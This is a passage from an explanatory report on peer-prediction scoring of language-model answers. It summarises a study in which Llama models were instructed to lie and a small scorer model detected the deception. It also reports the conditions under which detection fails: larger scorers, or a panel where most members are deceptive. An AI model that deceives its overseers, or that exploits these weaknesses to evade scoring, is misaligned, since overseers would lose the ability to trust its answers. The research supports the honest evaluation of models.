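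Methods that use predicted reports could do better if the models that answer correctly can also predict which mistake the others will make. The evidence so far isn't encouraging, since the surprisingly popular rule did worse than a majority vote in the earlier test on language models' answers.

### Using one model's answer to predict another's

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, ICLR 2026) adapts a peer prediction mechanism by Schoenebeck and Yu for language models. The adapted mechanism works on long written answers as well as multiple-choice ones, and nobody has to know the correct answer or supply a prior.

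To score model A's answer to a question, the organiser also collects an answer from model B and uses a third model, the scorer, to predict B's answer. The scorer first receives three other questions with both models' answers, so that it has examples of how each one responds. It then receives the new question and A's answer. The organiser calculates the probability that the scorer assigns to the exact text of B's answer, then repeats the calculation without any of A's answers. Model A's score is

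log(probability of B's answer with A's answer / probability of B's answer without it).

If A's answer raises the probability from 20% to 40%, A scores ln(2) = +0.69. If it lowers the probability to 10%, A scores −0.69. The organiser repeats this with every other model in B's place and with any other scorers, then averages the results.

In the two-state model from earlier sections, a forecaster with a favourable signal expects

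0.58 × ln(0.58/0.50) + 0.42 × ln(0.42/0.50) = +0.013

if she answers "favourable", and −0.039 if she lies. The scorer replaces the organiser's forecast in the original method by Miller and colleagues.

Qiu and colleagues suggest that a well-informed answer can help predict a mistaken one, just as someone who has solved a tricky problem can often guess where others will go wrong. A scorer that could make such predictions would reduce the reward for common errors. But if the scorer mainly predicts that B's answer will resemble A's, the common error will still earn the highest score.

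### Results with a very small scorer

The researchers used 37,079 questions from 85 fields, including mathematics, law and medicine. All had known answers, which the method didn't use, and none was a forecasting question. In the training experiment, the panel was four copies of Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, and the researchers instructed one copy to deceive. The scorer, SmolLM, had only 0.135 billion parameters.

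In one experiment, training an 8-billion-parameter model on 50,000 deceptive answers made it less accurate. Further training on 120,000 pairs of answers restored most of the lost accuracy. Each pair had one answer with a high peer-prediction score and one with a low score. Choosing pairs by these scores worked better than using a model judge that rated answers directly, whether the judge had 135 million or 7 billion parameters.

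In other tests, Qiu and colleagues asked models with 2, 8 and 27 billion parameters to answer either honestly or deceptively. Model judges did worse than random guessing when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction could still identify deception when the model was more than 100 times the size of the scorer. The researchers think this is because a weak scorer can't work out the answer itself and relies more on the answer it receives, so a deceptive answer harms its prediction more.

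The advantage disappears with larger scorers. The table shows the correlation between each method's scores and whether the answers were correct, for participants with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters.

| Parameters in the scorer or judge | Peer prediction | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.135 billion | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.36 billion | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
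| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

With a 7-billion-parameter scorer, wrong answers tended to score higher than correct ones, while a judge of that size did better than any version of peer prediction. Qiu and colleagues recommend choosing a scorer by testing it on questions with known answers. That is hard to do for forecasts about 2040, and a scorer that works for one subject may not work for another. The correlation between average score and average accuracy was 0.80 across fields within mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge.

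### What the theorems assume

Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium under this method, and that no other equilibrium gives any model a higher expected score. The proof assumes that the participants and the scorer share a prior about how likely each combination of answers is, and that the scorer reports its probabilities honestly. Unlike the argument for the Bayesian truth serum, it doesn't assume conditional independence.

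However, "honest" here means that a model gives the answer it arrived at. If most models arrive at the same misconception, giving it is honest, and the theorem doesn't imply that a correct answer will score higher. The proof also covers only lies that change a model's own answer according to some rule. It doesn't cover a model that ignores its answer and uses an easy-to-compute cue that other models also use.

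A second theorem requires a large and varied panel instead of a common prior. It assumes that the participants' and scorers' priors are drawn independently from one population, with limits on how much the priors differ and how strongly one answer can predict another. If both limits are a factor of about 2.7 and there are four possible answers, the formula requires about 1,470 participants and the same number of scorers to ensure, with 95% probability, that a model gains at most 0.1 per comparison by lying. That potential gain is still larger than the difference of 0.05 between honesty and lying in the two-state model.

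The theorem gives a sufficient panel size, not a necessary one, so smaller panels may work too. But 1,470 copies of one model wouldn't meet the theorem's conditions, because they aren't independent draws. A scorer with 0.135 billion parameters and a participant with 8 billion also probably don't come from the same population.

### When most of the panel is deceptive

The theorems don't rule out collusion, so the appendix reports tests on panels of four Llama models with one, two or three deceptive members. With a 7-billion-parameter scorer, honest answers scored higher than deceptive ones when one model was deceptive, but lower when two or three were.

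A scorer with 0.36 billion parameters did better. It still scored honesty higher than deception when two of the four models were deceptive, but the results were mixed when three were. The researchers also checked whether a single model would gain by switching from honesty to deception while the others stayed the same. With the small scorer, honesty scored higher overall in all three panels.

The deceptive copies each followed the same kind of instruction without actively colluding, and copies of one model may well invent similar lies. A panel of models with similar training could also give similar false answers by accident.

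Qiu and colleagues also considered whether their method just rewards answers that resemble the majority's. They ran it on three honest and three deceptive models from different families and found the same advantage for small scorers. This is some evidence against that explanation, but the deceptive models had been told to lie. For forecasts about AI, a more relevant test would be how the method performs when most honest models share a mistake.

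### Human experts who consult the same models

A survey of human experts can pick up the models' shared errors if the experts draft their forecasts with the same few models. Suppose 100 experts would forecast a benchmark score of 40% on average, with a standard deviation of 15 points. Half of them consult a model that forecasts 30% and give its forecast as much weight as their own. Their forecasts then average 35%, with a standard deviation of 7.5 points. The whole panel's average falls to 37.5%, and its standard deviation falls to 12.1 points.

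If all 100 experts did this, the standard deviation would be 7.5 points and the between-expert variance would fall by three quarters. Consulting different models would help only a little if those models gave nearly the same forecast. Paying experts to match one another would make the problem worse, because such payments encourage people to follow public signals, and the model's answer would act as one.

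Experts could also ask a language model what their colleagues will say. Their predictions would then become more alike, and any gap between the panel's actual and predicted opinions might reflect the model's mistakes about the field rather than anything the experts know.

Consulting a model may still make an expert's forecasts more accurate. The review *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) describes a preregistered study in which AI assistance improved people's forecasts, even when the researchers had prompted the assistant to be overconfident. If many experts on a panel consult models, their forecasts can become more accurate but less diverse.

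Spiro looked for signs that models had influenced forecasters on Metaculus. For 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT launched in November 2022, the study compared the community's forecasts from before that month with those from February 2023 onwards. The forecasts had moved towards the three models' later answers, but also towards the actual outcomes. After accounting for the outcomes, Spiro found no significant influence from the models.

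This result is weak evidence about current practice. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it measured, and it covered a period when few forecasters could have been using language models regularly. In addition, Metaculus reports a median, which hardly moves if a minority of forecasters copy a model.

The study also did not measure whether forecasters' predictions had become more alike. Spiro found no change in the variance of the community's forecasts, but that variance was between questions. If the community forecast was 20% on one question and 80% on another, those figures could stay the same even if every forecaster moved to the community's number on each question.

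A survey team could measure how consulting a model changes the spread of experts' forecasts. It could collect each expert's forecast before she consults a model, then ask which models she normally uses and for what. It could then give a random half of the panel access to a model and compare the spread of the two groups' revised forecasts. With 50 experts in each group, the team would easily detect a fall in the standard deviation from 15 points to 7.5, but it could easily miss a fall to 12.
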